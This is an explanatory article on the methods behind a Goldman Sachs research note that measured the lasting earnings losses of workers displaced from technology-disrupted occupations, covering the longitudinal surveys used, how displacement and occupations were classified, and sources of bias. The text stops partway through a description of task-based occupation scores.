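# How Goldman Sachs measured the lasting losses of workers displaced by technology in its April 2026 study

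## What the study asked and whom it compared

Job displacement means losing a job because of a layoff, a workplace closing or the elimination of a position. It does not include quitting. Technology is one of several causes. A firm may cut its typists because it has bought word processors or because it has lost its biggest customer. Most displaced workers eventually find other work, but their pay, job security and savings can stay lower for years afterward. Economists call this lasting damage scarring.

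On April 6, 2026, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published a research note that tried to measure scarring among Americans whose occupations had shrunk because of technology. The fullest public account is Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. Mei and Rindels identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment in each decade since 1980, then followed more than 20,000 people through federal surveys that interview the same individuals over many years. Their main result was that, in the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced from the shrinking occupations grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of workers who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of workers displaced from other occupations.

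Real earnings are earnings adjusted for inflation. If pay and prices both rise by 3% in a year, real earnings have not moved.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. In an invented example, two clerks each earn $40,000, measured in constant prices. Ten years later, the first clerk's real earnings have grown by 30%, to $52,000, and the second's by 20%, to $48,000. Their growth differs by 10 percentage points, but the second clerk earns about 7.7% less than the first, not 10% less, and earns more than at the start. A worker can therefore be scarred, in the economists' sense, without ever earning less than before the layoff. The press accounts of the Goldman note do not give any group's growth rate, so an outsider cannot convert the 10 points into a percentage shortfall or a dollar amount.

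### Three groups, two comparisons

The study sorts people into three groups. Technology-displaced workers lost a job in an occupation that Mei and Rindels had identified as technology-disrupted. "Other displaced" workers lost a job in a more stable occupation. Never-displaced workers have no such job loss on record.

The study separates the first two groups by occupation, not by the reason for the particular layoff. Sor (2026), in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'*, a Business Insider article, at one point describes the second group as people who lost their jobs "for other reasons", but the phrase Sor quotes from the note is "more stable occupations". If filing clerks are on Goldman's list, a filing clerk whose employer went bankrupt counts as technology-displaced. A worker in a growing trade who was replaced by a machine counts as other displaced. Putting some ordinary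 layoffs in the technology group is a flaw for some purposes, but it is easier to defend in a study of what happens afterwards, because the bankrupt firm's filing clerk still has to look for work in an occupation with fewer and fewer openings.

Comparing workers displaced by technology with other displaced workers shows whether losing a job in a shrinking occupation is worse than losing one elsewhere. Both groups were laid off, searched for work and started again without seniority at a new employer. The harm from those shared experiences cancels out in the comparison, leaving the extra harm of coming from an occupation that employers need less.

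The comparison with never-displaced workers measures the total loss from being displaced by technology, including the part that any displaced worker would suffer. Subtracting one headline gap from the other gives a rough estimate of that shared part. If technology-displaced workers fall 10 points behind never-displaced workers and 5 points behind other displaced workers, then other displaced workers fall about 5 points behind never-displaced workers. On these figures, any displaced worker could expect about half of the total shortfall.

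Both comparisons are subject to what economists call selection, in which a difference that existed before an event can look like its effect. People in disrupted occupations may have had less schooling, or lived in towns with weaker job markets, and their pay might have lagged even if nobody had laid them off. The never-displaced group raises a version of the same problem, because researchers can only identify its members afterwards. People who go decades without a layoff probably had steadier employers and better luck than most, so comparing displaced workers with them can exaggerate the harm from a layoff.

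The press accounts do not mention people who left a shrinking occupation before losing their jobs. On the reported definitions, a typist who foresaw the decline and retrained as a nurse counts as never displaced, as does one who kept the job until retirement. The study therefore measures the harm of losing a job in a declining occupation but leaves out any harm the decline did to workers who were not displaced.

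### What Mei and Rindels measured

Earnings growth was one of several outcomes the study measured. Together, the accounts by Lichtenberg, Sor and Wallace (in the CNN wire story *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*) describe outcomes ranging from the search for the next job to marriage. They do not always make clear which comparison group a result refers to.

| Outcome | Comparison group in the press accounts |
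|---|---|
| Time taken to find a new job | Other displaced workers |
| Real pay on starting the new job | Other displaced workers |
| Growth of real earnings over ten years | Both groups, separately |
| Later spells of unemployment | Other displaced workers |
| Kind of occupation entered | Not stated |
| Wealth and home ownership | Not stated |
| Marriage | Never-displaced workers |

Mei and Rindels used the kind of occupation to explain the other outcomes. They looked for occupational downgrading, a move into work that is more routine and requires less analysis and less dealing with people. The last two rows extend the idea of scarring beyond the labor market, to whether people bought homes later or were less likely to marry.

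The comparison group in the right-hand column affects how much we can learn about technology from each result. Search time is compared with that of other displaced workers, so any difference bears directly on technology. The marriage result, as Lichtenberg reports it, compares displaced workers with peers who never lost a job, and a similar gap could appear after any layoff.

### A note for clients, known through the press

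The study is a Goldman Sachs research note, a short report that the bank's economists write mainly for clients. Academic papers in this field normally include their equations and full tables of estimates, and referees review them before a journal accepts them. A client note doesn't have to meet either requirement, though the economists may well have done the same work without publishing it.

The April note does not turn up on Goldman's public sites, though the bank puts some of its notes on the open web. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) links to one from August 2026 at a public Goldman address. Outsiders know the April note through the reporters who quoted it and through a summary in a follow-up note that Mei wrote in October. That follow-up also reached the public through the press, in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting'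 scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The reporters agree on the main findings and quote enough of the note to establish its central claims in Goldman's own words. Where their paraphrases disagree with those quotations, the quotations are more reliable. Wallace writes that technology-displaced workers' real earnings were 10 percentage points below those of non-displaced workers after ten years, but the sentence Lichtenberg quotes from the note is about earnings growth, not the level of earnings. Lichtenberg's April article also carries a notice that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the result.

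So the press accounts supply the outline of the method: the source of the data, the approximate number of people, the rule of thumb for choosing occupations, the groups and the outcomes. Much of what a specialist would ask for next is not public:

- the list of technology-disrupted occupations, and the test for deciding that technology, and not trade or changing tastes, caused a decline
- the rule that turned survey answers into a count of displacements
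- the equation behind the estimates, and its control variables, which are the traits (age or schooling, say) that a statistical comparison holds constant
- the number of people in each group, and the margins of error

The size of each group may matter most. Mei and Rindels followed 20,000 people in total, but only some of them ever lost a job, and fewer still lost one in a disrupted occupation. A ten-year estimate based on a few thousand workers would be fairly reliable, but one based on a few hundred, split again by age or schooling, would not.

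### Why Goldman looked backward

Wallace presents the note as an attempt to judge the longer-run effects of losing a job to AI, using the recent past as a stand-in. In August 2025, Goldman economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong had already estimated that 6 to 7% of the US workforce would lose their jobs if AI came into wide use, within a range of 3 to 14%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), dated March 18, gives the same central estimate and spreads the losses over a transition of about ten years. Wallace translates this into about 11 million people, or a little over a million a year. That fits what the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said the same month in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026): the country could lose a million or two jobs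 a year, maybe more, without a "job apocalypse".

By June the estimate had risen to around 9% of workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, according to Briggs in a podcast whose transcript Goldman Sachs has published. Briggs said the calculation combined a forecast that AI will raise productivity by 15% with the historical relation between productivity gains from technology and the displacement of workers. Fortune (2026) had reported the same 15% forecast in January. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the size of the historical relation in its account of Goldman's report of October 22, 2026. In past data, each 1% of technology-driven productivity growth went with a cumulative rise of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in the rate at which people lost their jobs. At the upper figure, 15% growth gives 9%, so the October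 report says "up to" 9%. Slower hiring, at 0.2 points for each 1%, adds a further 3% drag on employment.

The productivity forecast was also 15% in August 2025. If Goldman did the same multiplication then, a result of 6 to 7% implies a historical relation of 0.4 to 0.47 points for each 1%. The revision would then reflect a new estimate of that relation, with no change in Goldman's view of how much AI can do. The published accounts do not explain the revision.

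Goldman's economists held throughout that the economy as a whole would cope. In 2025, Goldman Sachs called the likely effect "transitory" because new kinds of work would employ displaced workers, and expected unemployment to rise by half a percentage point in the meantime. In June, Briggs argued that since American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, creating jobs 5% faster would be more than enough to reabsorb the displaced. Five percent of 30 million is 1.5 million, one year's share of Briggs's 15 million. In the historical data that Zhao describes, the rise in unemployment after a burst of productivity growth had faded after about two years.

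The unemployment rate can recover while displaced workers still earn less than they used to. A bookkeeper who loses a job at 50 and becomes a cashier is no longer counted as unemployed, but may earn less until retirement. Mei and Rindels set out to measure these lasting losses, which forecasts of total employment don't capture. They had to study workers displaced by earlier technologies, because ChatGPT had been public for less than four years when they wrote and nobody yet had ten years of earnings after losing a job to it.

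Using the past in this way assumes that AI will affect displaced workers roughly as computers and earlier office machines did. A point made by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in the June podcast gives reason for caution. He said that the balance between jobs created and jobs destroyed differs from one period to the next, and that since the late 1970s creation has mostly fallen short, especially for workers without a college degree. Goldman's data begin at almost the same time, so the lasting losses Mei and Rindels found date from decades when new work for these workers was scarce. The losses could be different in a period with more or less of it.

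The average loss in the April note also does not apply to all 15 million people in the forecast, because some of them would move by choice and never count as displaced in a survey. Briggs's figure covers workers "leaving or being displaced from their positions". Briggs at first described them as people who would be "reallocated to new positions", a change of wording that Lichtenberg points out.

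## The surveys that followed the same people for decades

A study like Goldman's classifies workers as displaced based on what they told an interviewer. Mei and Rindels took workers' job histories from the National Longitudinal Surveys, a group of panel surveys that interview the same people repeatedly and are sponsored by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Lichtenberg describes two cohorts, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and one in the 1980s, but does not name the surveys. The description matches the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79) and its successor, the NLSY97. The figures below come from the BLS's *NLSY79 Data Overview* and *NLSY97 Data Overview*.

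| | NLSY79 | NLSY97 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth years | 1957–1964 | 1980–1984 |
| People at the first interview | 12,686 | 8,984 |
| Interviews every year | 1979–1994 | 1997–2011 |
| Interviews every two years | Since 1994 | Since 2011 |
| People interviewed in round 30 (NLSY79) or 20 (NLSY97) | 6,413 (2022) | 6,713 (2021–22) |

The two starting samples total 21,670 people, which fits the press figure of more than 20,000, but that figure probably counts everyone who was first interviewed. The NLSY79 stopped interviewing most of its military members after 1984, and it stopped interviewing 1,643 economically disadvantaged members who were neither Black nor Hispanic after 1990. That left 9,964 people eligible in the NLSY79, or 18,948 across both surveys. Any total above 20,000 must therefore include people whose last interview was in 1990 or earlier, too early to show what happened to them in later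 decades.

Both surveys also recruited extra Black and Hispanic respondents so that researchers could study those groups separately. To calculate a national average, researchers have to give these respondents less weight. The press accounts do not mention whether Mei and Rindels did so.

### From an interview to a displacement

Researchers use a series of answers about each job to work out whether a respondent was "displaced", since nobody in these surveys reports it directly. The questions appear in the *Employer Supplement* (1988), a booklet from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. NORC's interviewers filled one in for every employer a respondent had worked for since the previous interview. An invented filing clerk, interviewed in August 1991, shows how the answers fit together.

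1. The clerk gives dates for the old job, which began in March 1988 and ended on February 12, 1991.
2. The interviewer hands over a card listing reasons for leaving, and the clerk picks "layoff".
3. The clerk describes the work in ordinary words, and a coder later turns the description into a Census occupation code. Goldman's method depends on this code, because it determines whether the clerk came from a technology-disrupted occupation.
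4. The clerk started another job on June 3. A computer program fills in the calendar between the two dates, giving about 16 weeks without work. The clerk also says how many of those weeks went on looking for a job.
5. The old job paid $8.00 an hour and the new one pays $7.20, a cut of 10% before any adjustment for inflation.
6. At the 1992 interview, the clerk has not gone back to the old employer, so the researcher treats the layoff as permanent.

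The last step comes from *The Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adult Workers* (Kletzer and Fairlie, 2003), an earlier study of the NLSY79. Without this step, an auto worker laid off for six weeks and then called back by the same factory would count as displaced. Kletzer and Fairlie also required the lost job to have averaged at least 25 hours a week and left out anyone enrolled in school that year.

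Most of the choices in such a study concern step 2. The usual definition of displacement excludes firings, as Gustafson notes in *Effects of Job Displacement on Younger Workers* (1999), because workers must have lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Several other answers on the card are harder to classify.

| Reason for leaving | Do Kletzer and Fairlie count it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
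| Layoff | Yes, if permanent | Some people who were fired may prefer this answer |
| Workplace closed | Yes | People who left shortly before the closing may say they quit |
| Program, project or job ended | No | Could describe a position that the employer abolished |
| Temporary or seasonal job ended | No | The worker expected it to end |
| Discharged or fired | No | Could hide a cut in staff |
| Quit | No | Some people quit because they expect a layoff |

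The third row matters most in a study of technology. An employer who buys new software may let a worker's contract run out, and the worker could truthfully answer that the job ended. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Proposed Changes to NLSY97 Round 20* also lists retirement as a reason for leaving a job, and a 60-year-old bookkeeper who left under pressure might choose it. Mei and Rindels had to decide how to classify all these cases, but their rule is not public.

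Before 1984, the NLSY79 questionnaire had a single answer for layoffs and plant closings, and it grouped temporary layoffs with permanent ones. Kletzer and Fairlie began their study in 1984 for that reason. Goldman's list of disrupted occupations starts in 1980, so Mei and Rindels either accepted a looser definition of displacement for the first few years, which included a deep recession, or left out the job losses from those years.

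One question in the 1988 survey came close to what Goldman wanted to know. Interviewers asked people whose plant had closed why they thought it had closed, and the first answer on the list was "automation or modernization," ahead of foreign competition and bankruptcy. But people who answered "layoff" skipped the question, so a typist who lost a job at an office that stayed open could not name the word processor as the cause. The main clue to technology's part in a job loss is therefore the worker's occupation code.

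The occupation codes themselves contain errors. The National Longitudinal Surveys' guide, *Employer History Roster*, warns that people describe the same job in slightly different words from year to year, and that coders may interpret the same words differently. According to the surveys' *Industries* page, the industry codes of people who had not changed jobs matched from one interview to the next only about 80% of the time between 1979 and 1986. Coding improved from 1994, when interviewers began reading back the previous answer and asking if it was still correct. If occupation codes were about as unreliable in the 1980s, some technology-displaced workers ended up in the "other displaced" group and vice versa. Such random mixing makes the two groups look more alike, so the true difference between them could be larger than the 5 points Goldman found.

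### What repeated interviews add

A one-time survey can ask people whether they lost a job recently and what they earn now. The government's Displaced Worker Surveys do this, asking people to look back three to five years. Such a survey has no record of the same worker's pay from well before the loss, or of what happened ten years after it.

Kletzer and Fairlie followed young workers from two years before a job loss to five years after. Over the whole eight years, displaced men earned 24.8% less than men who never lost a job, but much of that gap evidently reflected differences between the men that had nothing to do with losing a job. The earlier records let Kletzer and Fairlie measure each man against his own past earnings, and they used the men who kept their jobs to estimate how fast pay would normally have grown. By that method, the shortfall was about 18% in the year after the loss and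 9% after five years, even though the displaced men's average pay, in 1993 dollars, rose from $17,264 in the year of the job loss to $23,021 five years later.

Dated histories also let researchers put events in order. Lichtenberg reports a result for workers who retrained within three years of losing a job, and calculating it required knowing when each worker lost the job and when the training took place. Researchers also need dates to place a second spell of unemployment, a home purchase or a marriage in that sequence. Two of the National Longitudinal Surveys, the NLSY79 and the NLSY97, cover training, marriage, income and assets. Few data sources follow the same person's pay and private life for so long.

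These two surveys have an advantage even over other panel surveys in recording why people left their jobs. Kletzer and Fairlie chose the NLSY79 over the older Panel Study of Income Dynamics partly because the older survey did not distinguish layoffs from firings. It also focused on heads of household, so it had much less information about women.

### Ages missing from the two cohorts

The four decades of data don't cover the whole American workforce. Each cohort consists of people born within a narrow range of years, who grow older as the survey goes on. Neither cohort includes anyone born from 1965 through 1979. The table shows each group's age in the middle of each decade.

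| Year | NLSY79 members | NLSY97 members | Ages 25–64 with nobody in either survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 21–28 | Not yet interviewed | 29–64 |
| 1995 | 31–38 | Not yet interviewed | 25–30 and 39–64 |
| 2005 | 41–48 | 21–25 | 26–40 and 49–64 |
| 2015 | 51–58 | 31–35 | 25–30, 36–50 and 59–64 |

The oldest members of the NLSY79 turned 30 in 1987 and were 32 when the decade ended. The data therefore don't include workers like a secretary who lost a job at 50 in 1985 after a whole career at a typewriter. Goldman's findings about the office machines of the 1980s come entirely from people who were young when the machines arrived and had decades left to change direction.

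Nobody in either survey reached 50 until 2007, so the evidence on late-career job loss comes from a single cohort and starts with the 2008 financial crisis. Goldman reports that older displaced workers do worse than younger ones. Age may well be the reason, but many of the younger workers lost their jobs in the 1980s or 1990s, when the technology and the job market were different. Separating the effects of age and period requires comparing people of different ages who lost jobs in the same year, and in most years these surveys include only one or two narrow age groups.

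A ten-year follow-up narrows the age range further. The data run to about 2022, so only workers who lost a job by about 2012 have ten years of results. In 2012, the oldest NLSY79 members were 55 and the oldest NLSY97 members were 32. The headline ten-year figure therefore includes almost nobody displaced after 55, and everyone in it displaced after about 32 was born between 1957 and 1964.

The samples represent people who were living in the United States in 1979 and in 1997, so they also leave out immigrants who arrived after the relevant year, however long they have worked there since.

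### Faulty memories and missed interviews

Interviewers ask about everything since the last interview, so the quality of the record depends on how long ago that was. The gap was about twelve months in the early years and doubled under the two-year schedule, though it is sometimes longer. According to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Interview methods and target universe*, the NLSY79's 2018 round began that September, and its 2020 round ended in December 2021. Someone interviewed at the start of the first round and the end of the second had to recall more than three years, even without missing a round.

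People who miss rounds can come back. In the NLSY97, the number interviewed rose from 6,734 in round 18 to 6,947 in round 19. Interviewers ask returning members about the whole period they were away. In an example from the survey's guide, a person last interviewed in 1984 who returns in 1989 reports five years of work history in one interview. The survey's staff say that inconsistencies from this practice have not been a major problem. Even so, a worker who lost a job and found another within three weeks could easily forget it four years later, while few people would forget eight months without work. If short spells go unreported more often than long ones, the displacements in the data will look more harmful than displacements are on average.

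Forgotten dates make it harder to measure how long a job search took. When NLSY97 members remember the month but not the day, survey staff enter the 1st for the start of a job and the 28th for the end, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Employers & Jobs* guide. If a worker lost a job on May 3 and started another on June 25, but remembered only the months, the rule would shorten the gap from 53 days to 4, from May 28 to June 1. When both days are missing, the rule would shorten a gap by about four weeks on average, which is as large as the extra month that Goldman found technology-displaced workers needed to find a new job. The error cancels out if both groups of displaced workers forget dates equally often, but the finding would be less reliable if one group remembered better.

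The two-year schedule also leaves gaps in the earnings data. Interviewers ask about annual earnings for the previous calendar year, so every other year is missing, including, for some workers, the year they lost their job. Hourly pay is easier to trace because interviewers collect it for each job. But the NLSY79's staff don't edit reported pay, even a figure like $25,000 an hour, so each researcher has to decide which values to believe.

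Some participants left for good. By 2022, interviewers were reaching about half of the original NLSY79 sample, partly because of the early cuts and deaths. The NLSY97 kept about 75%. If people whose lives fell apart after a layoff were harder to find, Goldman's estimates would understate scarring. The estimates could also overstate it, if people who recovered and moved to a better job in another city stopped answering.

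### From 20,000 people to a few hundred

Kletzer and Fairlie started with the same 12,686 people as the NLSY79 half of Goldman's sample and ended with 812 displaced workers and 2,648 who had never been displaced. They excluded the military sample, required three years of work without a displacement before the job loss they studied, and counted only each person's first such loss. Their data covered only ten years of job losses. Goldman had a second cohort and a much longer period, so it should have found more displaced workers, but it then had to divide them by occupation.

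The numbers below are invented, to illustrate how quickly a large survey can shrink.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Interviewed at the start | 20,000 |
| With a long enough record of work and earnings | 14,000 |
| Displaced at least once | 5,000 |
| Displaced from a technology-disrupted occupation | 1,000 |
| College graduates among them | 250 |

What remains has to support an estimate of earnings growth, which varies enormously from person to person. One worker's pay doubles in ten years while another's falls by a third. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, is 60 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between two groups, in the usual sense of a range that would capture the true value 95% of the time, is then

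margin = 1.96 × 60 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. Comparing the 1,000 technology-displaced workers with the other 4,000 displaced workers gives a margin of about 4 points either way. A gap of 5 points, like the one Goldman reported, would just stand out from chance. Now compare the 250 graduates with 1,000 graduates displaced from other occupations. The margin doubles to about 8 points, and the same 5-point gap could easily be an accident of who happened to be in the sample.

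Kletzer and Fairlie's published margins of error suggest that this illustration is, if anything, generous. Five years after the job loss, they estimated a shortfall in annual earnings of 9% for men, give or take about 9 points, and 12.5% for women, give or take about 15 points. The data therefore could not rule out a full recovery for women. Those estimates came from 812 displaced workers split only by sex. Goldman reported separate results for younger, college-educated and urban workers, and for people who lost their jobs in recessions. Each of those groups contains only some of the technology-displaced workers, so its results are less certain than the headline figures.

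## How occupations disrupted by technology were identified

Mei and Rindels sorted displaced workers by occupation, so their results depend on which occupations they counted as disrupted. According to Lichtenberg, they chose the occupations in which technology had cut employment most steeply in each decade since 1980.

Worker counts are enough to rank occupations by how far employment fell, but deciding which declines technology caused requires a judgment or a statistical test, and the press accounts do not describe one. Wallace writes of occupations "usurped" by innovations, and Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) quotes the note's own term, "technology-disrupted occupations". The CHRO Association's *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years*, a summary for human-resources executives, mentions "shrinking, routine-heavy roles". If that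 is accurate, Mei and Rindels also considered the kind of work people did, but Lichtenberg and Wallace do not mention this.

The ranking also depends on whether decline is measured by an occupation's number of workers or by its share of all jobs. Suppose total employment grows from 100 million to 120 million while the number of bookkeepers grows from 1 million to 1.1 million. Bookkeeping's share of all jobs then falls from 1% to 0.92%, even though it has more workers. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, prefer shares because the size of the labor force changes. Lichtenberg's phrase "employment declines" suggests, but doesn't confirm, that Goldman used the number of workers.

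Job titles also change. Deming and colleagues, who track American occupations back to 1880, had to convert old census codes into consistent categories. They also warn that some of the growth in managers may be title inflation. For example, a firm that renames its office supervisor "office manager" removes a supervisor from the statistics without changing anyone's work.

### A different list for each decade

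A single list of disrupted occupations for all four decades would put many workers in the wrong group. Large offices still employed pools of typists in 1980, but word processors, and later managers who typed their own letters, made most of them unnecessary. A typist who lost a job in 1988 was therefore leaving a disappearing occupation, while a travel agent who lost one that year was not, because online booking did not yet exist. Telephone companies began replacing operators with automatic switches long before 1980 and continued afterward, so operators could belong on the lists for several consecutive decades.

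Technology can also help an occupation for decades and then harm it. Deming and colleagues cite evidence that inventions between 1940 and 1980 tended to make office clerks more productive and to create more clerical work. Since 1990, secretarial and back-office jobs have fallen by more than half as a share of employment. Retail sales jobs in the United States shrank later, falling by 850,000, or 25%, between 2013 and 2023. Deming and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to better technology in online shopping.

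Bank tellers show how long the delay can be. The economist James Bessen noted in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that American banks employed about as many tellers after installing cash machines as before. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers would therefore count as stable on a list for the 1990s, even though cash machines had taken over some of their work.

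Switching lists at the end of each decade can put similar workers in different groups. If travel agents joined Goldman's list in 2000, an agent who lost a job in December 1999 would count as "other displaced" and a colleague who lost one a month later as technology-displaced. Both would spend the next ten years looking for work in the same collapsing trade. Cases like these make the two groups look more alike than they are.

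### The 25 occupations in Goldman's October report

The April list is not public, but Briggs used a list of 25 occupations in the report of October 22, 2026, and Zhao reproduces that list in full. The table groups the occupations by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Office records | File clerks, order clerks, payroll clerks, bookkeepers, data entry workers, typists and word processors, proofreaders, computer operators, office machine operators |
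| Money and insurance | Bank tellers, cashiers, bill collectors, insurance underwriters |
| Printing, photographs and film | Photo processors, typesetters, prepress technicians, binders, movie projectionists |
| Communication, transport and utilities | Telephone operators, mail sorters, dispatchers, shipping clerks, longshoremen, travel agents, meter readers |

赵 introduces the occupations as those most vulnerable to AI, but the article attributes their disruption to older technologies: digital cameras for photo processors, spelling checkers for proofreaders, and remotely read meters for meter readers. Lichtenberg describes them as occupations that past technology upended.

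Employment in the 25 occupations fell by about 25% on average in the five years after the technology arrived, or roughly 5.6% a year. Photo processors fared worst, losing nearly 60% of their jobs, or about 17% a year.

An employer can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave or by dismissing workers. If employers had only done the first, hardly anyone would have lost a job, and there would be few technology-displaced workers to study. Briggs found that rising separations, meaning departures of every kind, contributed more to the shrinkage than falling hiring. The yearly separation rate rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. A previously stable occupation with both changes would shrink by 4.5% a year, or about 21% in five years, which is not far from the 25% that Briggs reports.

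However, separations include quits, so the October figures show that people left these occupations faster but not how many lost their jobs involuntarily.

The press coverage does not show that Mei and Rindels used the same 25 occupations in April as Briggs did in his October note. Briggs measured employment over the five years after a technology arrived, while Mei and Rindels ranked declines decade by decade. Longshoremen are one reason to doubt that the lists match, because shipping containers had eliminated much of their work before 1980, when the April study's first decade begins. The lists probably overlap, since typists, file clerks and telephone operators would be obvious choices for either, but October's figures for the 25 occupations are not results of the April study.

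### Workers in the wrong group

Because the study sorts workers by occupation, it counts a typist whose firm went bankrupt as displaced by technology and leaves out anyone replaced by a machine in a stable occupation. The October figures support a rough guess at how common cases like the typist's are. Suppose that 5 of every 100 typists lose their jobs in an ordinary year for reasons unrelated to technology, and that technology adds another 3.8 if the whole rise in separations is treated as job losses. Technology would then account for 3.8 of the 8.8 losses, or 43%, and the other 57% of the typists counted as displaced by technology would have lost their jobs anyway.

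Errors in the occupation codes also put people in the wrong group. Suppose there are 1,000 workers who truly belong in the technology group, whose earnings grow by 12% over ten years, and 4,000 other displaced workers, whose earnings grow by 20%. The true gap is 8 points. Suppose also that coders mistakenly put 200 people from each group into the other.

| Group as recorded | Truly technology-displaced | Truly other displaced | Average growth |
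|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-displaced | 800 | 200 | 13.6% |
| Other displaced | 200 | 3,800 | 19.6% |

The measured gap is 6 points, a quarter less than the true one. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (p − q)

where p is the share of the recorded technology group who truly belong there (here 0.80) and q is the share of the recorded comparison group who really belong in the technology group (0.05). Since p − q is at most 1, and is positive so long as the codes are better than guesswork, random errors pull the measured gap toward zero. If Goldman's codes were as unreliable as in this example, its 5-point gap would correspond to a true gap of about 6.7 points.

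Wrong occupation codes distort the comparison with never-displaced workers less, because they cannot cause someone who never lost a job to be counted as displaced. If never-displaced workers' earnings grew by 22%, the true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.4 points.

All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to how people fare afterward, which may not be true. People with patchy work histories may describe their past jobs more vaguely, and coders may then put a disproportionate number of struggling workers under a general heading such as "office clerk". If that heading is on the list, the errors could widen the gap.

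### Imports, offshoring and lost customers

Occupations can shrink for reasons other than technology. Clothing factories closed because Americans bought imported clothes, and employers moved some data entry and bill collecting to cheaper countries. Economists call this confounding, which happens when a second cause changes along with the one under study and the effects of the two get mixed together.

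Sometimes the causes of a job loss can't be separated even in principle. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a research group with close ties to labor unions, recalls the alarm in the early 2000s over white-collar offshoring made possible by information technology. A data entry worker replaced by a contractor abroad lost the job to cheaper labor, but the contractor could not have done the work without a fast data link. Photo processors are awkward to classify for a different reason. Their customers stopped using film, so technology removed the demand for their work instead of automating it.

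Unlike random coding errors, confounding with trade can make the measured gap either too large or too small. Suppose earnings grow by 16% for workers who lose their jobs to technology, 20% for most other displaced workers, and 8% for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The true technology gap is then 4 percentage points.

- If a quarter of the people in the technology group really lost their jobs to imports, the group's average falls to 14%, and the gap appears to be 6 points.
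- If the workers hit by imports are instead in the comparison group, and make up a tenth of it, that group's average falls to 18.8%, and the gap appears to be 2.8 points.

Excluding occupations disrupted by trade from the list can therefore create the opposite error, unless the researchers also remove workers hurt by imports from the comparison group.

There is some evidence that imports do more damage than technology. In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US local labor markets. Employment fell in areas whose industries faced competition from Chinese imports. In areas with a lot of work that computers could do, total employment changed little, but jobs shifted toward the top and bottom of the pay scale. These results are for places, not individual workers, but they suggest that if Goldman's technology group included workers hurt by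 imports, technology would look more harmful than it was.

One way to distinguish the effects of technology from those of import competition is to check whether an occupation shrank in every industry that employed it. Typists disappeared from hospitals, law firms and city halls, none of which compete with imports. Sewing machine operators worked mainly in clothing and textiles, where imports could also explain the decline. By this test, the October list seems fairly unlikely to include jobs lost to imports, because its only factory production jobs are in printing and photo processing.

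The April list could be more exposed, because factory work declined so much in the years it covers. Deming and colleagues show that blue-collar jobs fell from about 40% of employment in 1960 to 20% by 2010. From 1970 to the early 2000s, output per hour also grew faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy, which suggests machinery was a cause. But imports can also raise average output per hour, because the least productive factories tend to close first.

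### Choosing occupations after they have shrunk

Mei and Rindels drew up their list knowing how each decade had ended, which nobody could have known in 1980. In a hypothetical example, ten occupations look equally threatened by computers in 1980, and each has the same number of displaced workers. Four go on to shrink, and their displaced workers fall 5 points behind other displaced workers. The other six adapt, and their displaced workers fall only 1 point behind. Researchers who select the four with hindsight would find a loss of 5 points, but the best forecast anyone could have made in 1980 is the average for all ten, 2.6 points.

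This affects how far the April results can serve as a guide to AI. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* ranks telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors among those at highest risk of replacement by AI. But like a forecaster in 1980, nobody today knows yet which high-risk occupations will shrink and which, like bank tellers in the 1990s, will not. Goldman acknowledges this problem for its October list. According to 赵, the bank treats the 25 occupations as close to an upper limit for the jobs that AI will affect most.

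Choosing the occupations in hindsight also builds part of the result into the method. A file clerk who lost a job in 1982 counts as technology-displaced if employers cut filing jobs across the 1980s as a whole, but those later cuts also made it hard for the clerk to find another filing job. Workers displaced from any group of occupations chosen for falling employment, whatever the cause, would probably fare worse than people from "more stable occupations". The 5-point gap therefore measures the harm of coming from an occupation that shrank. To isolate the effect of technology, Mei and Rindels would also need displaced workers from occupations that shrank just as much for other reasons, and the press accounts mention no such group.

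### Scoring occupations by their tasks

Labor economists have a method that looks at the tasks in an occupation, so it doesn't rely on knowing which occupations shrank. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced it in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, which a programmer can reduce to explicit rules, such as sorting forms or calculating a payroll. Computers are much less able to replace people at tasks that need judgment, persuasion or physical adaptation to changing surroundings, and they make some of the workers who do those tasks more productive.

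To measure this, Autor, Levy and Murnane used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US Labor Department examiners had rated the demands of thousands of jobs. Autor and Dorn, in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), reduced the ratings to three scores for each occupation. The abstract score reflects mathematics and the planning and direction of work. The routine score reflects finger dexterity and work to set standards or tolerances. The manual score reflects coordination of eye, hand and foot. They combined the three into an index of routine task intensity:

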